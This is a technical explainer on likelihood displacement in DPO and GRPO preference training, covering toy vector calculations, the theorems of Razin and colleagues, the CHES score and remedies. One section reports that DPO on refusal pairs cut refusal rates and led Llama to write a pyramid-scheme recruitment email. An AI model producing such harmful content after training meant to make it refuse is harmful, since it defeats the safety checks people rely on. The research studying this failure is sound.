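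Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the average log probability of the preferred responses even though the loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning.

Several groups had reported by 2024 that the preferred answer's probability can fall during preference training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers also fell on test prompts, so the effect isn't limited to the training examples. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe it.

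### Five steps in the wrong direction

If training moves only the hidden state, the weighted average W̄ appears in both pushes and cancels, so h moves in the direction

W_No − W_Never = (−2, 0) − (−3, 1) = (1, −1)

A step of 0.2 adds (0.2, −0.2) to h. The logit of *Yes* rises by 0.4, while those of *No* and *Never* fall by 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities after one such step and after five are:

| | Before | After one step | After five steps |
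|---|---|---|---|
| *Yes* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| *No* | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| *Never* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| Odds of *No* over *Never* | 6 | 9 | 44 |

With β = 0.1, the loss improves at each of the five steps, falling from 0.693 to 0.598, while the model switches from mostly answering *No* to almost always answering *Yes*.

### Training on a single prompt

Ordinary preference training uses long responses and thousands of prompts, so many things could lower the probability of the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes by training on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response.

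They used 1,000 prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking if the model would say a given statement about whether the ends justify the means. They first trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B for one pass over all the prompts to answer in one word. The target was *No*, *Never*, *Maybe* or *Perhaps* for statements that fit the view that the ends justify the means, and *Yes*, *Yeah*, *Sure*, *Certainly* or *Absolutely* for the others. They then chose one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it, with one preferred and one dispreferred token.

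They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. They also tried DPO without the initial supervised training, and another loss called IPO, which penalizes the squared distance between the growth in the log-odds and a target. The target was 50 at their settings. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

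| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | DPO | DPO, no supervised training | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | *Yes* over *No* | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | *No* over *Never* | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | *Yes* over *No* | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | *No* over *Never* | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | *Yes* over *No* | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
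| Llama-3-8B | *Sure* over *Yes* | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

In the main DPO runs, where the preferred token's lost probability went depended on the pair. When training favored *Yes* over *No*, it went to other spellings of *Yes*, such as " yes" with a leading space. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of it went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. In OLMo-1B, training for *No* over *Never* raised the probability of *Yes* by an average of 0.40 within five steps, and *Yes* gained in all eight stable runs. In Llama-3-8B, training for *Sure* over *Yes* raised the probability of *Maybe*, *No* and *Never* in some runs.

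These shifts often didn't last. By step 25, the probability of " no" in OLMo-1B had risen by 0.90 and *Yes* was no longer among the biggest gainers. By step 100, " no" had gained 0.40 and " No" 0.44, so the model had returned to a negative answer, but with different tokens from the preferred one. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of *Sure* after 100 steps was 0.86 higher than before DPO in all five stable runs. The preferred token also ended higher than it started in both Gemma-2B settings and for *Yes* over *No* in OLMo-1B. These four settings don't count as displacement at step 100, because the formal definition compares the start with the end. The experiments are better evidence that a model can shift toward the opposite answer during training than that it stays there.

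The preferred token's probability also fell without the initial supervised training, but opposite answers gained probability less often. They gained notably only in Gemma-2B, where training for *No* over *Never* raised the probability of *Yes* by 0.40 after five steps in seven of ten runs. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of *Sure* fell to almost zero because " certain" replaced it, and then recovered.

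The falls were mostly smaller with IPO, perhaps because the learning rate was a tenth as high. The exception was *No* over *Never* in OLMo-1B, where *Yes* had gained 0.50 by step 25 in all ten runs, before " no" became dominant again.

### What pushes the preferred token down

Razin and colleagues explained these results with a theorem about a single prompt and single-token responses. It assumes that training adjusts the hidden state and the unembeddings directly, and it describes the rate of change at one moment of training. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and other losses that depend only on the gap, because the choice among them affects only the speed of the change.

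P⁺ and P⁻ are the current probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻. The log probability of y⁺ changes in proportion to the sum of five terms. The table gives each term's value when *No* is preferred to *Never*, with |h|² = 3.89 as before.

| Term | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| (1 − P⁺) \|W_y⁺\|² | 0.4 × 4 = +1.60 |
| P⁻ \|W_y⁻\|² | 0.1 × 10 = +1.00 |
| −(1 − P⁺ + P⁻) ⟨W_y⁺, W_y⁻⟩ | −0.5 × 6 = −3.00 |
| −Σ_z P(z \| x) ⟨W_z, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩, over all other tokens z | −0.3 × 2 = −0.60 |
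| (1 − P⁺ + P⁻) \|h\|² | 0.5 × 3.89 = +1.95 |

The first four terms come from moving h, and add up to the −1.00 found earlier. The fifth comes from updating the unembeddings.

The first term is positive because moving h towards W_y⁺ raises the logit of y⁺. It is small when y⁺ is already likely, since its probability can't rise much further. The second term is positive because moving h away from W_y⁻ lowers the logit of y⁻, which leaves more probability for the other tokens.

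The third term measures how closely the two unembeddings align. If they have a large dot product, moving h away from W_y⁻ also moves it away from W_y⁺, which lowers the logit of the preferred token. This formalizes the idea that similar answers cause displacement.

The fourth term is the effect of other tokens. If a token's vector points in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻, the training step raises that token's logit, which draws probability away from y⁺. The term weights each token by its current probability.

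How much of the fall we attribute to similarity and how much to other tokens depends on where we put the origin. Adding (2, 0) to all three unembeddings changes neither the outputs nor the training. *No* is then at (0, 0), so its dot product with *Never* is zero and the third term disappears. The pull of *Yes* grows from −0.60 to −1.20, and the first four terms still add up to −1.00. The total is always

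⟨W_y⁺ − W̄, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩

This doesn't depend on the origin. Along the direction from *Never* to *No*, the dot products are −4 for *Never*, −2 for *No* and 2 for *Yes*, and their weighted average is −1. The dot product for *No* is higher than the one for *Never* but below the average, so moving h in this direction makes *No* less likely.

### Why an opposite answer can gain

A second theorem describes where the probability goes. For any token z other than y⁺ and y⁻,

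Δ log P(z | x) ∝ ⟨W_z, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩ + c

where c is the same for all these tokens. The token that gains the most, in proportion to its current probability, is the one whose unembedding extends furthest in the direction of the difference. A token's current probability doesn't affect its place in this ranking. A token that the model almost never chose can therefore become the most likely one after enough steps.

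To explain the opposite answers, Razin and colleagues split the difference W_y⁺ − W_y⁻ into a part along W_y⁺ and a part at right angles to it. They relied on earlier evidence, including work by Mikolov and Park, that directions among these vectors carry meaning. *No* and *Never* are both negative answers, so their unembeddings should share a component for negation, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share. What remains may have little to do with *No* as a negative answer, and other tokens in that direction can be unrelated to *No* or opposite in meaning.

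Their measurements fit this account. The part at right angles to W_y⁺ was longer than the part along it in every setting: 2.26 against 1.62 for *No* over *Never* in OLMo-1B, and 3.14 against 0.16 for the same pair in Gemma-2B. But it was also longer for *Yes* over *No*, where the main DPO runs didn't favor opposite answers.

Subtracting the vector for *Never* from the vector for *No* can cancel the push towards negation, but *Yes* gains on *No* only if the difference also has a component towards *Yes*. In the toy vectors, the first coordinate represents affirmation against negation, and the second represents emphasis. In the original example, *Never* is at (−3, 1), which is more negative than *No*, so the subtraction leaves a component of +1 towards *Yes*. If *Never* were at (−2, 1), it would be exactly as negative as *No*, and the difference would be (0, −1). Moving h in that direction would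 make *Never* less likely and raise the probabilities of *Yes* and *No* by the same factor, so the odds between them would stay the same.

### When the output layer trains too

The five steps towards *Yes* kept the unembeddings fixed. If training also updates them, DPO adds a multiple of h to W_y⁺ and subtracts the same multiple from W_y⁻. All other unembeddings stay the same, because the changes that the two pushes would make to them cancel. For the first small step, the changes in log probability are as follows, again in units of η:

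| Part of the model updated | *No* | *Never* | *Yes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | −1.00 | −3.00 | +3.00 |
| Unembeddings | +1.95 | −5.84 | −1.95 |
| Both | +0.95 | −8.84 | +1.05 |

The |h|² term outweighs the other four, so *No* now becomes more likely. The probability of *Yes* still rises by a slightly larger factor, and both increases come from a drop in the probability of *Never*.

The outcome depends on the lengths of the vectors, which can't be determined from the model's outputs. If we double every unembedding and halve h, all the logits stay the same. But moving h then changes *No* by four times as much (−4.00), and updating the unembeddings changes it by a quarter as much (+0.49), so *No* would fall by 3.51. Training on the same preference pair can therefore raise *No* in one model and lower it in another, even if the two models gave identical outputs before training.

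### The dispute over squeezing

Ren and Sutherland instead attributed the fall in both responses' probabilities to the squeezing effect, in which probability moves towards already likely tokens when training pushes an unlikely one down.

Ren and Sutherland had derived squeezing for a setting where h is fixed and training updates only the output layer. Razin and colleagues replied with a proof that displacement can't occur in this setting when training uses single-token responses to one prompt. The push on y⁺ cancels the squeezing, which leaves only the |h|² term of the first theorem, and that term is never negative. Yet the preferred token's probability did fall in the single-prompt experiments, where y⁺ and y⁻ followed exactly the same text. Within this theory, movement of the hidden state must have caused those falls.

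Ren and Sutherland acknowledge in an appendix that the two pushes cancel when the preceding texts are identical. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the texts are dissimilar, and leave the interaction between the two pushes for future work. This matters for longer responses because, once the preferred and dispreferred responses diverge, their later tokens follow different texts with different hidden states, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

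The proof therefore shows that squeezing can't be the complete explanation, but it may still contribute in ordinary preference training. Ren and Sutherland used full responses in their experiments. They write that the conclusions of Razin and colleagues "align with ours well", although the two groups attribute the fall to different parts of the model.

Later work still uses the squeezing explanation. In 2025, Ren still attributed the fall in both responses' probabilities to squeezing, but also used the model with directly adjustable hidden states to identify harmful tokens before an update. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes the problem to an oversized push against the dispreferred answer, not to preference training itself.

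### Earlier explanations

Before these theorems, researchers had proposed several other causes of displacement. In 2024, Pal and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues both attributed it to pairs of similar responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the papers making this claim measure similarity in different ways. Pal and colleagues, for example, used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Edit distance would miss the similarity in meaning between *No* and *Never*.

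Tajwar and colleagues also suggested that a model may have too little capacity, or that training examples may interfere with each other. Neither is necessary for the drop, since in the single-prompt experiments the preferred token's probability fell even when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example.

Additional examples can still make displacement worse. Suppose training on another prompt, with hidden state h′, favors token u⁺ over u⁻. If neither of them is y⁺, this changes the log probability of y⁺ after the original prompt in proportion to

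⟨h, h′⟩ [P(u⁻ | x) − P(u⁺ | x)]

In the example, *Yes* has a probability of 0.3 and *Never* has a probability of 0.1. Training the model to prefer *Yes* over *Never* on another prompt would therefore lower the probability of *No* on this one if ⟨h, h′⟩ is positive. Razin and colleagues found a positive dot product for every pair of prompts they used, in all three models.

In 2024, Rafailov and other co-authors proposed another explanation, the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the preferred responses follow the reference model's distribution, as they might after supervised training on them, their average log probability is already at its maximum, and any change to the model's probabilities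 lowers it. For example, if two preferred responses are equally common and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, their average log probability is −0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the average falls to −0.78.

This argument is valid for averages over many responses, but it doesn't explain the single-prompt results, where only one token was preferred and its probability could have risen to 1. The preferred answer's probability also fell in models without the initial supervised training, so the fall doesn't require that stage.

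### Changing the loss

One remedy is to add a supervised loss on the preferred response, with weight λ. This adds λ|a|² to the rate at which the response's log probability changes, where a is the gradient from before. The added term is never negative, so a large enough λ prevents the fall. In the example with fixed unembeddings and β = 0.1, the DPO part initially contributes −0.05 and the supervised part 1.22λ, so any λ above about 0.041 makes *No* more likely. DPOP, a variant by Pal and colleagues, instead adds a penalty that applies only while the preferred response is less likely than it was at the start.

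The loss for full responses sums the log probabilities of all their tokens, so a few tokens can account for much of the drop in the preferred response's likelihood. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of this drop to outlier tokens whose likelihood falls sharply. Its regularization term for such tokens kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly constant during DPO.

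## From single tokens to whole responses

Most preference data pairs whole responses, not single tokens. The model computes the probability of each token in a response from a different hidden state. Razin and colleagues extended their theory to this case and found that the similarity of both the hidden states and the unembeddings matters.

### How the tokens of one response affect the other

Suppose the two responses start with different tokens. (If they share an opening, the same analysis applies from the first token that differs.) Both first tokens follow the same prompt, so both pushes move the same hidden state, as with single-token responses. After that, the tokens in each response follow different text. The simplified model gives each preceding text its own adjustable hidden state, so moving the dispreferred response's later hidden states doesn't affect the preferred response.

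However, both responses use the same unembeddings, so lowering the probability of a token in the dispreferred response also changes the logits at every position of the preferred one, in proportion to the dot product of the hidden states at the two positions. A pair of 200-token responses has 40,000 such interactions.

Let h⁺ₖ be the hidden state just before token k of the preferred response, and h⁻ⱼ the one just before token j of the dispreferred response. The log probability of the preferred response then changes in proportion to

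F + Σ α⁺ₖⱼ ⟨h⁺ₖ, h⁺ⱼ⟩ − Σ α⁻ₖⱼ ⟨h⁺ₖ, h⁻ⱼ⟩

where the sums run over all pairs of positions. F is the effect of moving the hidden states. The first position contributes ⟨W_y⁺ − W̄, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩ for the two first tokens, which can be negative. Each later token of the preferred response contributes |W_y⁺ − W̄|², which can't be.

The coefficients α lie between −2 and 2. Suppose one position has token a and the model's probabilities there are p, while another position has token b and probabilities q. Then

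α = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_z p(z) q(z)

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If both responses contain *help*, the model gives it a probability of 0.5 in both places, and many other tokens share the rest, α is about 0.25. Pushing *help* down in the dispreferred response then also pushes it down in the preferred one, provided the hidden states have a positive dot product. If a and b are different tokens that compete in both places, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, α is about −0.46, and pushing b down helps a.

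### The CHES score

Across three models and two datasets, Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. They therefore set all of them to one and dropped F, which leaves a score that needs only the hidden states. With H⁺ and H⁻ as the sums of the hidden states along each response, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − |H⁺|²

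A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula resembles the general condition for such a fall, ⟨a, b⟩ > |a|², but uses sums of hidden states in place of the gradients a and b.

For example, suppose the preferred response is *No thanks*, with one token per word. The hidden state is (1, 1) after the prompt and (2, 0) after *No*, so H⁺ = (3, 1) and |H⁺|² = 10. If the dispreferred response is *Not today* and the hidden state after *Not* is (3, 0), then H⁻ = (4, 1). The dot product is 3·4 + 1·1 = 13, and the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the dispreferred response is *Yes please* and the hidden state after *Yes* is (0, 2), then H⁻ = (1, 3) and the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The pair of refusals has the higher score, as intended.

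A longer dispreferred response can spoil this. Suppose it is *Yes please do*, and the hidden state after *Yes please* is (2, 2). This adds 8 to the dot product and raises the score from −4 to 4, above that of *Not today*. The same thing happens in real models, because the hidden states of different responses nearly always have positive dot products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on one dataset). A length-normalized version of the score uses averages in place of sums:

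| Dispreferred response | H⁻ | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not today* | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.75 |
| *Yes please* | (1, 3) | −4 | −1.00 |
| *Yes please do* | (3, 5) | 4 | −0.17 |

For two single-token responses, H⁺ and H⁻ both equal h, so the score is always zero. It can't distinguish training for *No* over *Never* from training for *No* over *Yes*, because that difference is in the unembeddings, which the score leaves out.

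### Testing the score

Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public datasets of instructions with ranked responses. They scored every pair and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on each subset separately.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the five subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model. The preferred responses lost much of their probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. A random ordering of five subsets would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss.

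They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the dot product of the responses' last hidden states. Neither predicted displacement. The preferred responses gained probability in almost all of these subsets, and the few decreases were small.

The comparison does not show how much of the score's success comes from length. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer. One such pair for Gemma-2B consisted of two hair-braiding tutorials, with 268 tokens in the preferred response and 564 in the other. A low-scoring pair for Llama-3-8B consisted of a 508-token crab bisque recipe and a useless 16-token reply. Neither alternative measure would reflect length in the same way, because the last-hidden-state measure uses only one vector per response and Razin and colleagues normalized the edit distance. Ranking the pairs by difference in length would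 have been a more demanding baseline.

### Where the probability goes

The score predicts how much probability the preferred response loses, but not which responses gain it. Another theorem by Razin and colleagues covers any third response z. If its first token differs from those of both training responses, its log probability changes in proportion to

c + ⟨W_z₁, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩ + Σ β⁺ₖⱼ ⟨hᶻₖ, h⁺ⱼ⟩ − Σ β⁻ₖⱼ ⟨hᶻₖ, h⁻ⱼ⟩

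Here c is the same for all such responses, z₁ is the first token of z, and W_y⁺ and W_y⁻ again belong to the first tokens of the two training responses. The hidden states hᶻₖ are those along z, and the β coefficients have the same form as the α coefficients. As in the single-token case, a response gains if its first token lies in the direction of the difference. But the signs of the β coefficients are hard to predict for an arbitrary response, so the theorem doesn't identify the kinds of response that gain. (A response that shares its opening with the preferred one generally gets an extra push up, and one that shares its opening with the dispreferred one gets an extra push down.)

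### Training to refuse, with the opposite result

Razin and colleagues therefore turned to a task where responses are easy to classify. SORRY-Bench is a set of 450 unsafe requests that a model should refuse. They used 435, about 370 for training and the rest for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most of the requests, each wrote two responses to every request. A judge model labeled the responses, and refusals counted as preferred. When both responses were the same type, a reward model chose between them.

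For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test requests. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, with no competing goal such as helpfulness.

One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in both of its original responses, starting one with "I cannot" and the other with "I can't". After training, it wrote the email.

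Training on two similar refusals seems to have shifted probability to the opposite kind of answer, as with *No* and *Never*. But training on two similar answers doesn't always favor their opposite. Refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses complied with the request, where a shift to the opposite would have raised them.

### Three remedies

They compared three ways to prevent the drop. The first keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The second adds a supervised loss on the preferred response. The third replaces the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which human raters labeled one response as a refusal and the other as compliance. The table shows the average change in the log probability of the preferred responses during training.

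| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO with a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised loss did, even though the preferred responses still lost probability. For Llama, a change of −27.7 in log-probability makes the average preferred refusal about a trillion times less likely, but this is only a factor of 2.5 per token for a refusal of 30 tokens, and the model can refuse in many other words. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant response tended to have the lowest scores, so the filtered training mostly made compliant responses less likely. The lost probability could then go to other refusals.

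The comparison has some weaknesses. Five percent of the training set is only about 18 pairs. The results held when the method kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when it kept more. Training on so few pairs also takes fewer steps, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not a rise. A random 5% of the pairs would have been a useful control. The human-labeled runs used a learning rate five times lower than the others, so better data may not be the only reason they succeeded.

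Changing the weights in the loss can also help. Razin and colleagues proved that weighting the preferred response's log probability more heavily than the dispreferred one's adds an upward push on it, much as a supervised loss does. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides each log probability by the response's length, so the preferred response gets the larger weight whenever it is shorter, which is common in pairs with a high CHES score.

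### Displacement in reinforcement learning

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in GRPO. It showed that GRPO amounts to preference training between the correct and incorrect answers to a question, with weights that depend on how many are correct. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one is weighted +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If six are correct, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73, so a model that is usually right is penalized strongly for each mistake.

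The researchers applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time, resetting the model after each. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to many questions became less likely. In two Qwen models, the likelihood of the correct answers to many questions rose very little. The researchers call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement". Removing the penalties on incorrect answers made the gains in likelihood much larger for most questions.

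Their theory leads to a group version of the CHES score that keeps the α coefficients instead of setting them to one. On 57 questions for the DeepSeek model, five of the ten with the highest scores were also among the ten with the smallest gains. A random ranking would have an overlap of about two. On 47 questions for a Qwen model, the overlap was six out of ten. These results support the idea behind CHES in a new setting, but they don't test the simpler score.

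The theory also ranks the tokens of incorrect answers by how much damage penalizing them does. In one incorrect answer to a question about how many odd primes are below 30, the model listed the primes correctly but then left out 29. The most damaging tokens to penalize in that answer included *odd*, *prime* and *intersection*. Exempting such tokens from the full penalty raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points, in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain, in the 3-billion-parameter model, is fragile because it depends on a 12.5-point rise on AMC, a test where each problem is worth 2.5 points. That model's score fell on two of the other four benchmarks.

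Displacement may be more damaging in search agents, which write a query, read the results, and then search again or answer. Their GRPO training often collapses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases. At first, the probability of correct responses stays flat while rewards rise. In one run, the probability then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while rewards kept rising. After that, it dropped sharply, gradients exploded and training failed.

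One cause is that good searches can precede wrong answers. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Penalizing the whole of such a response therefore also penalizes its good search. As the responses become less likely, the penalties have more effect and lower their probabilities further.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty when the total probability of a search or answer falls, and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the fall. With a large enough weight, the penalty prevented the collapse in all four models tested. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model trained with the penalty averaged 48% correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35% for the best published checkpoint before collapse. This is fairly good evidence that the falling probabilities contribute to the collapse,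 but the penalty also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which could stabilize training for other reasons.

### New losses and objections to filtering

Other researchers have changed the preference loss itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with other measures of how far the model has moved from the reference model. It derives a condition that such a measure must meet to prevent displacement, and proposes a loss called SquaredPO that meets it. In experiments, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, and the proof covers only the optimal solution, not the steps training takes to reach it. In the single-prompt experiments, much of the displacement was temporary and occurred during those steps.

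*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) instead proposes a bilevel method, in which one optimization problem contains another. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, attributes displacement to the gradients of a general family of losses that includes most DPO variants. If that is right, switching from one loss in the family to another would not be enough to prevent displacement.

Two papers from 2026 argue against discarding data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* accepts that filtering by CHES can work better than adding a supervised loss, but argues that similar pairs still contain useful information. It uses them to compare possible changes to the model instead of training on them directly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* keeps the difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum, a planned order of training examples. Its method, MixDPO, consistently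 outperformed DPOP, DPO with a supervised loss, and another loss designed to prevent displacement. These results suggest that a pair can be harmful under the DPO loss and still be worth keeping, which is consistent with the link between CHES and displacement.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. An exception is *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, which used Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model for images and text. Ordinary DPO did better than supervised training on one set of image captions but worse on several benchmarks, including MMBench, where it scored 84.9 against 86.2. A modified loss that weakens the push on dispreferred answers when they are already unlikely reached 89.6. These scores show that DPO can do worse than supervised training in a large model, but they don't measure displacement or test CHES.

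That method also gives more weight to plausible wrong answers, which often resemble the preferred answer, whereas CHES filtering keeps the pairs whose responses differ most. The two methods can favor the same pairs when a model writes both responses itself, as in the refusal experiment, because a compliant response can then be very different from a refusal and still be plausible.

### When displacement is harmless or useful

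Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign for general instructions, since preference training has improved many chat models. A request for a recipe has many good answers, so it matters little if one wording becomes less likely. But almost any displacement is harmful for a mathematics problem, which has few correct answers, and several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

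The lost probability can also go to good alternatives. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked responses outside the training pair and found that those similar in meaning to the preferred response became more likely.

Removing every downward push would not be a good solution either. When Deng, Ren and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on its correct answers, it scored 1.3 points lower on average in mathematics than with ordinary GRPO, even though the correct answers to most questions had gained more probability in the single-update tests.

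## How well token geometry predicts the side effects of training

According to the displacement theorems, training a model to prefer *No* over *Never* favors the tokens whose unembeddings extend furthest along W_No − W_Never. To explain why some of these tokens mean the opposite of *No*, Razin and colleagues rely on evidence that directions among the unembeddings carry meaning. That evidence alone doesn't show which tokens training will favor, because the dot product that captures meaning may differ from the one that governs training updates, and the theorems describe a simplified network.

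### Meaning and updates use different dot products

Park and colleagues found that angles between unembedding differences reflected meaning best under the causal inner product, which corrects for the uneven spread of the unembeddings. Gradient descent uses the ordinary dot product. A token could therefore be close to *Yes* under the causal inner product and still gain little when training pushes h towards *Yes*. This is an inference from the two papers together, and neither reports it.

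Gemma-2B is a good model for testing the mismatch, because the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning there. Single-prompt experiments on this model gave mixed results. After five steps of training for *No* over *Never*, *yes* was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in two of ten runs, and *Yeah* was in one. The top three also included irrelevant tokens, such as the Italian words *potrebbero* and *buoni*, although their probabilities rose by less than 0.0001. But without the initial supervised training, *Yes* was often among the tokens that rose most.

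These lists can't settle the question, because they rank tokens by gain in probability, while the theorem's ranking uses gain in log probability. A token whose probability rises from a trillionth to a millionth gains far more in log probability than one whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but these lists would rank it far lower.

In the example with *Yes*, *No* and *Never*, doubling every unembedding and halving h left the model's outputs unchanged, but the training step then lowered *No* instead of raising it slightly. That calculation assumed plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers such as Adam or RMSProp, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the gradients are steady, every parameter moves by about the same amount, η, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

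Suppose such an optimizer adjusts h and the unembeddings directly. It moves h by η(1, −1), just as gradient descent does, because both entries of W_No − W_Never have size 1. It moves W_No by η(−1, −1) instead of ηh, because both entries of h are negative. The log probabilities change as follows, in units of η:

| Optimizer | Vectors | *No* | *Never* | *Yes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | original | +0.95 | −8.84 | +1.05 |
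| Gradient descent | W doubled, h halved | −3.51 | −13.46 | +11.51 |
| Adaptive | original | +0.07 | −6.21 | +1.93 |
| Adaptive | W doubled, h halved | −1.47 | −7.60 | +5.47 |

The adaptive optimizer is less sensitive to the scale of the vectors, but *No* still changes from a slight rise to a fall. Unlike gradient descent, it also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every ordinary dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect gradient descent. If we rotate the example by 30 degrees, W_No − W_Never becomes (1.37, −0.37), but the adaptive step is still (1, −1). Moving h then raises the log probability of *Yes* by only 1.20η instead of 3.00η.

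In a real network, the optimizer rescales the gradients of the weights that produce h, rather than the gradient of h itself, so the change in h is harder to calculate. The theorems of Razin and colleagues assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their experiments used RMSProp, and opposite answers still gained probability, so this side effect doesn't require plain gradient descent. The experiments don't show how much the choice of optimizer changes which tokens gain probability.

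### The part of the difference at right angles

Razin and colleagues' explanation for opposite answers depends on the part of W_y⁺ − W_y⁻ at right angles to W_y⁺. In each setting, they measured the length of this part and of the part parallel to W_y⁺. The last column, calculated from their measurements, gives the share of the squared length that lies at right angles.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Along W_y⁺ | At right angles | Share at right angles |
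|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | *Yes* over *No* | 1.53 | 2.01 | 63% |
| OLMo-1B | *No* over *Never* | 1.62 | 2.26 | 66% |
| Gemma-2B | *Yes* over *No* | 0.94 | 2.57 | 88% |
| Gemma-2B | *No* over *Never* | 0.16 | 3.14 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | *Yes* over *No* | 0.49 | 0.71 | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | *Sure* over *Yes* | 0.67 | 0.71 | 53% |

The part at right angles is longer in every row, but the geometry almost guarantees this. If two unembeddings have equal length and a cosine of c, the share at right angles is (1 + c)/2, which is 50% for two unrelated tokens (c = 0) and higher for any pair with a positive cosine.

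The split also depends on where the origin is, which doesn't affect the outputs or the training. In the toy example, *No* is at (−2, 0) and the difference is (1, −1), so the share is 50%. Adding (3, −1) to every unembedding moves *No* to (1, −1). The difference now lies entirely along W_No, so the share is zero, but training still favors *Yes* as much as before.

The measurement therefore doesn't identify which tokens lie in the direction of training. A more direct test would be to calculate ⟨W_z, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩ for every token z in the vocabulary and compare the ranking with the observed changes in log probability.

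### Hidden states that share weights

The theorems let training move each text's hidden state freely, but training a real network can move h only through weights that all texts share. Let J be the matrix that records how each entry of h responds to each weight. A small step of gradient descent on the weights then moves h in the direction

M(W_y⁺ − W_y⁻), where M = JJᵀ

The free-hidden-state assumption amounts to replacing M with the identity matrix, which leaves the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻ unchanged. Without this assumption, the ranking of tokens depends on ⟨W_z, M(W_y⁺ − W_y⁻)⟩, and calculating that requires M as well as the unembeddings.

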